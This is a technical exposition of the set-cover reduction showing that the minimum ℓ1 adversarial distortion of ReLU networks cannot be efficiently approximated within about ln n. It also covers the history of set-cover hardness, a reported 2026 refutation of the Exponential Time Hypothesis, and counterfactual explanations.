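# Why the minimum adversarial distortion of ReLU networks is hard to approximate: the set-cover reduction

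## What the theorem claims and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network classifies it differently, such as a photograph of a stop sign that is labeled "speed limit" after a few pixels are changed. The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest alteration that changes a given network's classification of a given input. It measures how robust the network is at that input, and it is hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that it is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n for networks with n neurons, when the size of an alteration is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's values. Their proof encodes set cover,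 a classical covering problem, in the weights of a network.

The networks in question are ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. The layers of neurons between input and output are the hidden layers, and the output itself is a plain weighted sum. Small networks of this kind can compute some functions exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

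ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

whose output is always the larger of x1 and x2. (The last two terms add up to x2, and the first adds whatever x1 has over it.) Hardness proofs use little devices like this one as building blocks.

A classifier usually has one output score per class, but a single number is enough to compare two classes. Let F be the score of a rival class j minus the score of the current class c. F is also a ReLU network, and it is positive when j scores higher than c. Given a starting input x with F(x) ≤ 0, the problem is to find an input y near x with F(y) > 0.

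### Distance, and a two-input example

The usual measures of how near y is to x are the ℓp norms of the change δ = y − x, defined as (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p). The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, which Bollig calls the Manhattan distance. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input. The so-called ℓ0 norm counts how many inputs changed, but it is not strictly a norm.

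The minimum adversarial distortion, r0, is the infimum of the sizes of all changes δ with F(x + δ) > 0. Because F is continuous, the output reaches only 0 at distance r0 and a slightly larger change is needed to make it positive, so the definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum.

The linear classifier F(x1, x2) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 12 is a made-up example of a ReLU network with no hidden layers. At the input (1, 1), F = −5, so a change must raise 3x1 + 4x2 by more than 5 to make F positive. The smallest such change depends on the norm.

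| Norm | Cheapest change that brings F up to 0 | r0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | raise x2 alone by 1.25 | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 | raise x1 by 0.6 and x2 by 0.8 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | raise both by 5/7 | about 0.71 |

In ℓ1, the smallest sufficient change alters only the input with the largest weight. In ℓ∞, changing the second input by as much as the first doesn't increase the size of the change, so both move. In ℓ0, the answer is 1, since a large enough change to either input will do. The general formula for a linear classifier with weights w is r0 = −F(x)/‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, because a change of ℓp size r can raise the weighted sum by at most r‖w‖q and some change achieves that. Weng and colleagues use the same fact about dual norms to compute their bounds.

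The formula does not work for networks with hidden neurons. Once we fix which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the network is linear on the region of inputs where that pattern holds, and finding the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ change within the region is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But N hidden neurons have up to 2^N patterns. In *Reluplex*, a paper on an exact verification program of that name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note that a naive solver may split the problem into that many pieces. Their program avoids many of these splits in practice, but not in the worst case.

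### Bounds from below and from above

Because r0 is hard to compute, people usually settle for bounds. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the distortion of any example it finds is an upper bound on r0. A certified lower bound is a radius within which it has been proven that no adversarial example exists.

Both are easy to produce, badly, for the linear classifier above. In ℓ1, an attacker who only thinks of changing x1 needs a change of just over 5/3, or about 1.67. A lazy certifier might reason that a change of ℓ1 size s moves each input by at most s, so F rises by at most 3s + 4s = 7s, so nothing goes wrong within 5/7, or about 0.71. Both are right, and the true value, 1.25, lies between them. (The certifier's 0.71 is the ℓ∞ distortion from the table. That is no accident, since the argument only used the fact that no single change exceeds the sum of all of them.)

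Weng and colleagues measure the quality of a lower bound r by the approximation ratio α = r0/r, which is 1.75 for the lazy certifier. For an upper bound the fraction is inverted, which gives 1.33 for the attacker. These ratios describe a single instance, but the theorem is about guarantees. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if its answer is within a factor α of the true value for every network and every starting input, including those designed to defeat it. A constant α would be best, but Weng and colleagues let α grow with the number of neurons, so the algorithm may become less accurate on larger networks as long as the inaccuracy has a known limit.

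It might seem that guaranteed lower bounds and guaranteed upper bounds are different problems, one for certifiers and one for attackers. As far as the numbers go, they are the same problem. Suppose an algorithm always returns an L with

r0/α ≤ L ≤ r0.

Multiply through by α:

r0 ≤ αL ≤ αr0.

So αL is an upper bound within the same factor α, and dividing such an upper bound by α likewise gives a lower bound. Weng and colleagues state this as Proposition A.5 for the size of the smallest set cover, then apply it to distortions. They need it because an approximation algorithm for set cover finds a cover, whose size is an upper bound on that of the smallest cover, whereas the certifiers they study give lower bounds.

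The conversion gives αL as a correct upper bound, but it doesn't produce an adversarial example of that size. It also requires a proven α, so if an attack does well in practice but has no guarantee, dividing the distortion it finds by some factor doesn't give a certificate.

### What "hard" means, and what was known before

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes/no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" answer has short evidence, called a witness, that such an algorithm can check. Every question in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are equal.

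The question "Is there an adversarial example within distance r?" is in NP. The obvious witness is the example itself, which can be checked by running the network on it once and looking at the sign of the output. But Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that nobody had shown that the example can be written with a reasonable number of digits. They proposed the on/off pattern of the neurons as the witness instead, since a linear program can then find the input. A "no" has no such obvious witness because, as Soltanalian (2026) points out in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, it requires establishing an inequality for every input within distance r rather than finding a single input.

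A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore solve everything in NP, and P would equal NP. A problem that is NP-hard and also lies in NP is NP-complete. (Some authors write coNP-hard here, among them Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They ask the opposite question, whether every input is safe, and for the existence of a fast algorithm this makes no difference.)

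Katz and colleagues had already argued that exact verification is NP-complete. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Their network has one input per variable. For each clause it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where the q's are the clause's three terms as zeros and ones. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is, so these values add up to the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. They added a device to keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails, because with a tolerance of ε it accepts an input of 2ε. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that works, so the NP-completeness result still holds, and found that the problem stays NP-hard with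 a single hidden layer.

Weng and colleagues cite one other earlier result, from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which states that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues credit the argument essentially to Katz and colleagues.

### From exact hardness to a gap

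Exact hardness does not rule out a good approximation. The hardness might come entirely from instances where r0 is either r or 1.000001r, and an algorithm that was always within one percent would not need to tell those apart. Many NP-hard problems do have good approximations. Weng and colleagues give the example of MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm guarantees at least half the maximum number of edges.

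To rule out approximation one needs a gap reduction. It translates a hard yes/no problem into networks in such a way that

- a "yes" instance becomes a network with an adversarial example within distance r;
- a "no" instance becomes a network with none within distance αr.

No instance has a minimum distortion r0 strictly between r and αr. Suppose a fast algorithm returned an upper bound U with r0 ≤ U ≤ αr0. On a "yes" instance, r0 ≤ r, so U ≤ αr. On a "no" instance, r0 ≥ αr, so U ≥ αr. Comparing U with αr therefore solves the original problem unless the two are equal, and a guarantee even slightly better than α rules out that tie. So if the original problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm can have such a guarantee unless P = NP.

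Soltanalian gives a recent example of a gap reduction in which the gap is in the network's output rather than in a distance. He turns a formula made of three-term clauses into a network with one hidden layer. The network's largest output over inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly one third of the number of clauses that the best assignment satisfies. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas where no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of them. For such formulas with 600 clauses, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180. A fast algorithm that always found an input reaching 95 percent of the maximum would get at least 190 in the first case, so it would distinguish the two.

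How strong an inapproximability result a reduction gives depends on the size of the gap in the problem it starts from. A gap between 90% and 100% is constant. Set cover has a gap that grows with the size of the problem, so it suits a theorem with a logarithmic factor.

### The theorem

Weng and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 adversarial distortion of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n.

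The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the factor gets proportionally closer to ln n. The abstract uses 0.99 ln n instead. ln n grows slowly, from about 6.9 for a thousand neurons to 9.2 for ten thousand. The theorem concerns worst cases as n grows, and it rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks. It doesn't give the error on any particular network, so it doesn't imply that every fast certifier is off by a factor of nine on a network with ten thousand neurons.

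Weng and colleagues presented the hardness result at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, in a paper written mainly to introduce Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, two fast methods for computing certified lower bounds. They call the result a "motivating theorem" because, if no efficient method can come with a good guarantee, it is reasonable to build a fast method without one. The proof is in an appendix, and they thank Aviad Rubinstein in the acknowledgments for suggesting the use of set cover.

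The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, though people often remember it as a result for every ℓp norm. The paper's wording makes this mistake easy. Its introduction and overview of results both mention the minimum adversarial distortion without naming a norm, and the paragraph before the theorem defines r0 for a general ℓp ball, narrowing to ℓ1 only in its last sentence. Later citations tend to omit the norm too. Froese and colleagues, for example, describe the problem as "hard to approximate" without naming one. The ℓ1 result does not automatically extend to other norms, because in a network with d inputs, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sizes of the same change can differ by a factor of d, which can be far more than ln n.

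In the abstract, n is the number of neurons in the network, and in the formal definition of the problem it is the number of hidden nodes. But the logarithm comes from set cover, where n is the number of elements to be covered, and a network built from a set-cover instance may well need more neurons than the instance has elements. From here on, N is the number of hidden neurons and n is the number of elements.

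## Set cover and why it cannot be approximated well

An instance of set cover has n elements and d sets, and the task is to choose as few sets as possible so that every element lies in at least one chosen set. OPT is the number of sets in the smallest such cover. For example, a town may want to build as few fire stations as possible while still serving every house. The houses are the elements, and each possible site corresponds to the set of houses it can serve.

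The example that later sections turn into a network has the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets

{1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}.

No set contains all three elements, but any two sets do between them, so OPT = 2.

The minimum size can be smaller if we allow fractions of a set. A fractional cover gives each set a weight of 0 or more, so that for every element the weights of the sets containing it add up to at least 1. Its size is the total weight. In the example, every element lies in two sets, so giving each set a weight of 1/2 produces a fractional cover of size 1.5. This is the minimum, because adding up the requirements for the three elements counts each weight twice, which means twice the total weight is at least 3.

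An ordinary cover is a fractional cover whose weights are all 0 or 1, so the fractional optimum is never larger than OPT. It is also much easier to find, by linear programming, while finding OPT is NP-hard. The difference between the two optima will matter for networks with real-valued inputs, where an attacker can set an input to one half.

The two optima differ by a factor of only 4/3 here, but they can be much further apart. Let the elements be all strings of t bits except the all-zero string. For each element v, let one set contain the strings that share an odd number of 1s with v. (With t = 2, this is the three-set example.) Every element lies in 2^(t−1) of the 2^t − 1 sets, so a weight of 1/2^(t−1) on every set makes a fractional cover of size just under 2. An ordinary cover needs t sets, because fewer than t homogeneous linear equations modulo 2 in t unknowns always have a nonzero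 solution, which is a string the sets miss. With 1,023 elements, the fractional optimum is below 2 and OPT is 10.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the set that contains the most uncovered elements. On the three-set example it takes any set and then any other, which is optimal. It does worse on 14 elements arranged in two rows of seven, with these five sets:

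- the top row and the bottom row (7 elements each);
- columns 1 to 4 (8 elements);
- columns 5 and 6 (4 elements);
- column 7 (2 elements).

The two rows form a cover, so OPT = 2. But greedy starts with the block of 8. Each row then has three uncovered elements, so greedy takes the block of 4. Each row now has one uncovered element, and greedy takes the last column, using three sets in total. Each additional block, twice as wide as the widest so far, makes greedy use one more set, while OPT stays at 2. With 2,046 elements, greedy uses 10 sets.

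It can't do very much worse than that. Let each set that greedy takes cost 1, and split the cost equally among the elements that it newly covers. Number the elements in the order in which greedy covers them. Just before the step that covers element j, at least n − j + 1 elements are uncovered. The OPT sets of a smallest cover contain all of them, so one of those sets contains at least (n − j + 1)/OPT of them. Greedy takes a set at least as good, so element j pays at most OPT/(n − j + 1). Adding up the payments gives

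greedy ≤ OPT · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n),

and the sum in brackets lies between ln n and ln n + 1. For 2,046 elements it is about 8.2, against the factor of 5 that greedy actually loses in the example.

The proof still works if the fractional optimum replaces OPT, because some set always does at least as well as the weighted average. So OPT is at most about ln n times the fractional optimum, and solving a linear program is enough to estimate OPT to within that factor.

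Petr Slavík later showed that greedy's worst-case factor is ln n − ln ln n, up to an additive constant. The hardness results are usually stated for factors of the form (1 − o(1)) ln n. Greedy achieves one such factor in polynomial time, so a proof that goes through set cover can't rule them all out. It can rule out (1 − ε) ln n for each fixed ε > 0, and Theorem 3.1 of Weng and colleagues has to be read that way.

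### How to build a hard instance

The proof that no fast algorithm beats greedy by a constant factor combines a constraint problem with a partition system. The version here is from *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2014), which adapts constructions by Uriel Feige and Dana Moshkovitz.

The constraint problem, called label cover, has two groups of variables, U and V. Each variable u in U is linked to k variables in V, its neighbors. Each link translates every possible value of the neighbor into a value for u, and several values may have the same translation. Once we assign values to the variables in V, neighbors of u agree if their values translate into the same value for u. A satisfiable formula becomes a constraint problem in which some assignment makes all the neighbors of every u agree. An unsatisfiable formula becomes one in which every assignment leaves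 almost every u with no two neighbors that agree.

The partition system is a set of m points with many partitions, one for each value that u can take. Each partition divides the points into k pieces, which together cover all the points. Covering the points with pieces that all come from different partitions must take many more pieces. For example, take the four points 00, 01, 10 and 11, and divide them once by their first bit and once by their second. The two halves of either partition cover all four points, but one half from each partition always misses a point.

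The logarithm comes from the partition system. If each partition splits the m points into k pieces at random, a piece misses a given point with probability 1 − 1/k, so t pieces from different partitions leave about m(1 − 1/k)^t points uncovered. For large k, t must be about k ln m before this number falls below 1. The k pieces of a single partition cover every point, so the ratio is about ln m.

The elements of the set-cover instance are the points in separate copies of the m points, one copy for every u. The instance has one set for each variable v and each value β that v can take. In the copy belonging to each neighbor u of v, this set contains a single piece of one partition. The translation of β determines the partition, and v's position among the k neighbors of u determines the piece.

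If the formula is satisfiable, we can choose values that agree everywhere and, for each v, take the set for its value. The k pieces in every copy then come from the same partition and cover all the points, so these |V| sets form a cover.

Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable but some cover has fewer than (1 − 4/k) ln m · |V| sets. On average, the cover uses fewer than (k − 4) ln m pieces in each copy. So in at least a fraction 2/k of the copies it uses fewer than (k − 2) ln m pieces, which is too few to cover the copy if they all come from different partitions. In each of these copies, the cover must therefore use two pieces from the same partition, and these come from two neighbors of u with values that agree. Assign each v a random value from those whose sets are in the cover. Each of the two neighbors has at most k ln m such values, so they both get the agreeing values with probability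 at least 1/(k ln m)². If an unsatisfiable formula limits agreement to fewer than about one in (ln m)² of the u's, this assignment exceeds the limit, which is a contradiction.

That last condition is hard to meet because ordinary hardness results for constraint problems separate instances where all constraints can be satisfied at once from instances where at most some constant fraction can, and a constant fraction is far too large here. Much of the history below is about reducing this fraction without making the instance too big.

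### What n counts, and how many sets there are

The greedy algorithm's guarantee and Feige's theorem are both stated in terms of the number of elements. Moshkovitz, and Dinur and Steurer, refer to the "size" of the instance instead. In their proof, however, Dinur and Steurer bound this size by multiplying a bound on the number of u's by m, and that product bounds the number of elements.

Let M be the size of the constraint problem. Dinur and Steurer choose m = M^k, so the number of elements n is at most M^(k+1), and ln n is at most (1 + 1/k) ln m. Together with the gap above, this gives a factor of at least (1 − 5/k) ln n. By our calculation from their bounds, the 0.99 ln n in the abstract of Weng and colleagues requires k = 500 and an instance with at least M^500 elements. The reduction still runs in polynomial time because 500 is a constant.

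There are far fewer sets than elements. Each pair of a v and a value gives one set, so there are at most about M² sets, which is at most n^(2/k), or n^0.004 when k = 500. Feige's instances also have fewer sets than elements. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) reconstructs them with mR elements, divided into R blocks of m points, where R is the number of random choices available to a verifier that questions several provers. There is one set for each prover, question and answer, which gives roughly R sets, up to a logarithmic factor.

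So the ambiguity about n is harmless for these instances. Even a complete table of which set contains which element has at most n·d entries, and the logarithm of that is at most (1 + 2/k) ln n. This fails for general instances, because n elements have 2^n subsets and an instance could include most of them. The ambiguity is harmless for a network that needs neurons for each set as well as for each element only because the hard instances have few sets.

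### How the constant reached 1

Carsten Lund and Mihalis Yannakakis proved the first logarithmic hardness result for set cover. Each of their partitions had two pieces, a set and its complement. With k = 2, the random calculation above gives a ratio of ln m/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 ln m, which matches the constant they reached with a randomized construction. Their deterministic construction roughly squared the number of points, which halved the constant to 0.36. (Melder gives these constants as 1/2 and 1/4, with logarithms to base 2.) Moni Naor, Leonard Schulman and Aravind Srinivasan later found a deterministic construction as good as the randomized one. Feige raised the constant to 1 by using partitions with k pieces. With 10 pieces, the same calculation gives 0.95.

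The assumptions also had to improve, because a reduction that takes longer than polynomial time needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. With such a reduction, a fast algorithm for set cover only solves NP problems in that longer time. Lund and Yannakakis's reduction took n^polylog(n) time, where polylog(n) is a power of log n. Feige's took n^O(log log n) time because he repeated a questioning protocol about log log n times in parallel to reduce its error.

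Ran Raz and Shmuel Safra proved that set cover is NP-hard to approximate within a logarithmic factor, though with a small constant, and Noga Alon, Moshkovitz and Safra increased the constant. Moshkovitz then raised it to 1 by assuming the projection games conjecture, which asserts that constraint problems with suitably small error and few possible values are NP-hard. Dinur and Steurer proved the same result without the conjecture.

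| Result | Factor it rules out | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lund and Yannakakis, 1994 | below 0.36 ln n (0.72 with randomness) | some NP problem needs more than n^polylog(n) time |
| Raz and Safra, 1997 | c ln n for some small c | P ≠ NP |
| Feige, 1998 | (1 − ε) ln n | some NP problem needs more than n^O(log log n) time |
| Alon, Moshkovitz and Safra, 2006 | about 0.23 ln n | P ≠ NP |
| Moshkovitz, 2012 | (1 − ε) ln n | P ≠ NP and the projection games conjecture |
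| Dinur and Steurer, 2014 | (1 − ε) ln n | P ≠ NP |

(The randomized version of the first row needs the corresponding assumption about randomized algorithms that never err.)

Dinur and Steurer proved a theorem about parallel repetition, in which a referee asks each player several questions at once and accepts only if all the answers fit. Moshkovitz and Raz had already built constraint problems with small error in polynomial time, but at the error that set cover requires, the number of possible values became too large. Starting from a larger error and repeating the game could avoid this, but nobody knew whether repetition helps when the players' chance of winning is already small. Dinur and Steurer showed that, for this kind of game, if the best strategy wins with probability at most ρ, then r repetitions reduce that probability to at most (4ρ)^(r/4). A constant number of repetitions is therefore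 enough, so the reduction stays polynomial.

Theorem 3.1 relies on this result. The greedy algorithm approximates set cover within a factor of about ln n, so the result also determines the best possible constant for set cover. That argument doesn't extend to networks, because the greedy algorithm needs a set-cover instance and a general ReLU network doesn't come from one.

### Running times and the refuted hypothesis

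Assuming P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but not one that takes, say, n^(log n) steps. Weng and colleagues exclude more running times in Corollary 3.2. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm running in time 2^o(n^c) approximates the ℓ1 distortion within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where c is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. They cite Moshkovitz for the corresponding result about set cover.

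ETH is the hypothesis that for some constant a > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(av) steps in the worst case on formulas with v variables. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size at most s^b. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n^(1/b)) steps on instances of size n would then solve 3-SAT in 2^o(s) steps. This contradicts ETH, because standard techniques reduce the general case to formulas with few clauses, where s is proportional to v. The constant c in the corollary is essentially 1/b.

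Taken literally, the corollary had a flaw even while ETH stood. Set cover can't give a single c that works for all factors close to ln n. We can run the greedy algorithm until at most n^ε elements are uncovered, then cover those optimally by dynamic programming over their subsets. By the payment argument, the first phase uses at most (1 − ε) ln n · OPT + 1 sets, and the second uses at most OPT more. The total is within a factor of about (1 − ε) ln n + 2 of optimal, and the running time is roughly 2^(n^ε), where the exponent shrinks as ε does. (This simple version is worked out here; Dinur and Steurer cite a paper by Marek Cygan, Łukasz Kowalik and Mateusz Wykurz for the algorithm.) The corollary therefore has to let c depend on ε. For a factor of 0.99 ln n, c can't be much above 0.01.

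Then ETH turned out to be false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, and Anthropic followed with its own. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

up to a polynomial factor, and even counts the satisfying assignments. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies published proofs in the proof checker Lean. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary and self-contained proof of 18 pages.

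The premise of Corollary 3.2 is now known to be false, so the corollary proves nothing about running times, though its conclusion may still be true. Theorem 3.1 is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP, and the running times of the new algorithms are far from polynomial.

A weaker assumption restores the corollary. The new exponent is smaller than n, but only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For n = 2^10,000 variables, dividing by √(log n)/log log n (with base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant) reduces the exponent by a factor of about 7.5, whereas an algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.99) would reduce it by a factor of 2^100. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm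 can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any δ > 0.

Brunner and colleagues show that most lower bounds based on ETH survive under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. If a reduction turns formulas of size s into instances of size about s^b, then no algorithm for those instances runs in time 2^O(n^(1/b−δ)), for any δ > 0, and the same goes for gap reductions. For each fixed ε, Dinur and Steurer's reduction is polynomial, so it has some finite b. Since the corollary never specified c, a slightly smaller c absorbs the loss. It also absorbs the polynomial growth in going from a set-cover instance to a network. So for every ε > 0 there is a c > 0 such that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm running in time 2^o(n^c) guarantees a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for the ℓ1 distortion. (This application is worked out here. Brunner and colleagues don't treat set cover or networks.)

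The corollary follows from an assumption even weaker than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If 3-SAT requires time 2^(n^a) for some a > 0, any polynomial reduction will do. Dinur and Steurer used an assumption of this kind in 2014. They showed that if some NP problem can't be solved in time 2^(n^o(1)), then approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n takes time 2^(n^Θ(ε)). Weng and colleagues could have based their corollary on that result and avoided ETH. Refuting the weaker assumption would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and Fortnow writes that the OpenAI result doesn't come close to that.

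The refutation speeds up some covering problems in theory. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), it implies subexponential algorithms for k-Set Cover, the version in which no set has more than a fixed number of elements. This does not apply to the hard instances above, whose sets contain large portions of the m points. The refutation also does not make any verifier faster today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

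## Networks with on/off inputs

Weng and colleagues prove their result first for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1 (Theorem A.12), and then for real-valued inputs. The first proof prepares for the second and contains most of the idea.

### From sets to neurons

Take a set-cover instance with n elements and d sets. The network has one input for each set, and switching an input on (setting it to 1) means choosing that set. For each element i there is one hidden neuron, which computes

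hi = ReLU(1 − sum of the inputs whose sets contain i).

With 0/1 inputs, hi is 1 if no chosen set contains i, and 0 if at least one does. So the element's value, vi = 1 − hi, is 1 exactly when the chosen sets cover i. The output is

F = ReLU(v1 + ... + vn − n + 1).

If the chosen sets cover everything, the values add up to n and F = 1. If they miss any element, the values add up to at most n − 1 and F = 0.

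The starting input is all zeros, which corresponds to choosing no sets, so F = 0. The ℓ1 distance from it to another 0/1 input is the number of ones in that input, which is the number of chosen sets. Weng and colleagues state the two halves of the reduction as claims without writing out the proofs, which are short.

- Completeness: suppose r sets form a cover. Switching on their inputs gives F = 1 at distance r.
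- Soundness: suppose some input within distance αr gives F = 1. It has at most αr ones, and the corresponding sets form a cover. So if every cover has more than αr sets, there is no adversarial example within distance αr.

The nearest adversarial example therefore corresponds to the smallest cover, so r0 = OPT. An algorithm that approximates r0 within some factor also approximates OPT within that factor, so r0 is at least as hard to approximate as set cover.

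The network has n hidden neurons plus the ReLU at the output, so N = n + 1. It therefore doesn't matter here whether the logarithm is of the number of elements or the number of neurons, however many sets there are. The output ReLU only keeps F from going below 0. Without it, F is still positive exactly for covers, so a single hidden layer is enough.

For the three-set example, n = 3 and the network behaves as follows.

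| Inputs switched on | Element values | Their sum − n + 1 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| any one | two 1s and a 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest adversarial example is at distance 2, which is the size of the smallest cover.

### Why the proof fails for real inputs

If the same network can take any real numbers as inputs, setting all three to 1/2 gives every element a total of 1, so the output is 1 at a distance of only 1.5. These inputs are the fractional cover from the previous section. (The calculations under this heading are not from the paper.)

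An attacker can do better, because F only has to be positive, not 1, and it is positive whenever the h's add up to less than 1. With all three inputs at 0.34, each h is 0.32, so the h's add up to 0.96 and the output is 0.04 at distance 1.02. No distance below 1 works, because each input appears in two of the h's. The h's therefore add up to at least 3 minus twice the sum of the inputs, which is below 1 only if the inputs add up to more than 1. So r0 = 1, although OPT is still 2.

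The same thing happens for every set-cover instance. Each h is the larger of 0 and a linear function, so it is convex, and so is the sum of the h's. The region where that sum is below 1 is therefore convex, and finding its nearest point in ℓ1 is a linear program:

minimize the sum of the inputs uj, subject to

- uj ≥ 0 for every set j;
- hi ≥ 0 and hi ≥ 1 − (sum of the inputs whose sets contain i), for every element i;
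- h1 + ... + hn ≤ 1.

Negative inputs never help, because raising one to 0 makes the change smaller and can only lower the h's. A computer can solve this problem quickly and exactly, so these networks aren't hard on real inputs. Requiring the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem hard again, because it only adds linear constraints.

The program's value is at most the fractional optimum, since a fractional cover makes every h zero. It is also within 1 of that optimum, because we can turn any solution into a fractional cover by adding hi, for each i, to the weight of some set containing i, which increases the total weight by at most 1. So r0 can be far below OPT whenever the fractional optimum is. In the bit-string instance with 1,023 elements, r0 drops from 10 to just under 2.

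For this reason, the main proof needs a device that punishes inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

### The minimum change required

On/off inputs also arise in practice, since many classifiers take yes/no features. Someone who gets an unwelcome decision may want to know the fewest features that would have to change to reverse it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this the minimum change required. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper and explains that it would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.

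Given a classifier, an input x and a number k, the formal problem is to decide whether changing at most k features of x can change its class. For 0/1 inputs, the number of changed features is the ℓ1 distance, so the smallest k for which the answer is yes is r0. The altered input is often called a counterfactual explanation.

Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is easy for two simple models. For a linear classifier, an algorithm can rank the features by how far flipping each one moves the score toward the other class, then flip them in that order until the class changes. For a decision tree, it can work upward from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest flips needed to reach a leaf of the other class. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

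Barceló and colleagues' proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. This is set cover with edges as elements and vertices as sets, so every element lies in exactly two sets. The three-set example is a triangle. The researchers write the covering condition as a logical formula and translate it into ReLU neurons gate by gate. NOT becomes ReLU(1 − x), AND of m inputs becomes ReLU(sum − m + 1), and OR is a combination of the two. On 0/1 inputs, the OR simplifies to 1 − ReLU(1 − sum), which is the element value in the construction of Weng and colleagues, and the final AND is that construction's output. So the two papers use essentially the same network, though Barceló and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper.

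A reduction from general set cover can show that approximation within a logarithmic factor is hard, but a reduction from vertex cover can't rule out a factor of 2, because vertex cover has a simple algorithm that achieves it. The algorithm repeatedly picks an edge with no chosen endpoint and chooses both of its endpoints. The picked edges share no vertices, so any cover needs at least one vertex for each, and the algorithm chooses at most twice as many vertices as necessary.

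The reduction from set cover also matters when k is small. Trying every way to flip at most k of d features takes roughly d^k runs of the network, so a useful improvement would be an algorithm in which the exponent of d doesn't grow with k. Vertex cover has such an algorithm, which takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. Set cover probably doesn't, because it is complete for the class W[2], and most researchers expect no such algorithm for W[2]-complete problems. Since the reduction leaves k unchanged, there is probably no such algorithm for finding the minimum change in networks with one hidden layer either. (This consequence is derived in this report.) Barceló and colleagues use a related hierarchy of classes to compare networks of different depths. If the levels of that hierarchy are all distinct, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 35 hidden layers than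 for networks with five, provided the weights have few digits.

### Fewest changes and irreducible changes

Some work on explanations doesn't require the fewest changes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can change the class but contains no smaller set that can. In the on/off network above, this is a cover from which no set can be dropped. Such a cover is easy to find by starting with all the sets and dropping unneeded ones one by one, but it may be a poor approximation to the smallest cover. For example, if one set contains all n elements and n other sets contain one element each, the n small sets form such a cover, while OPT is 1.

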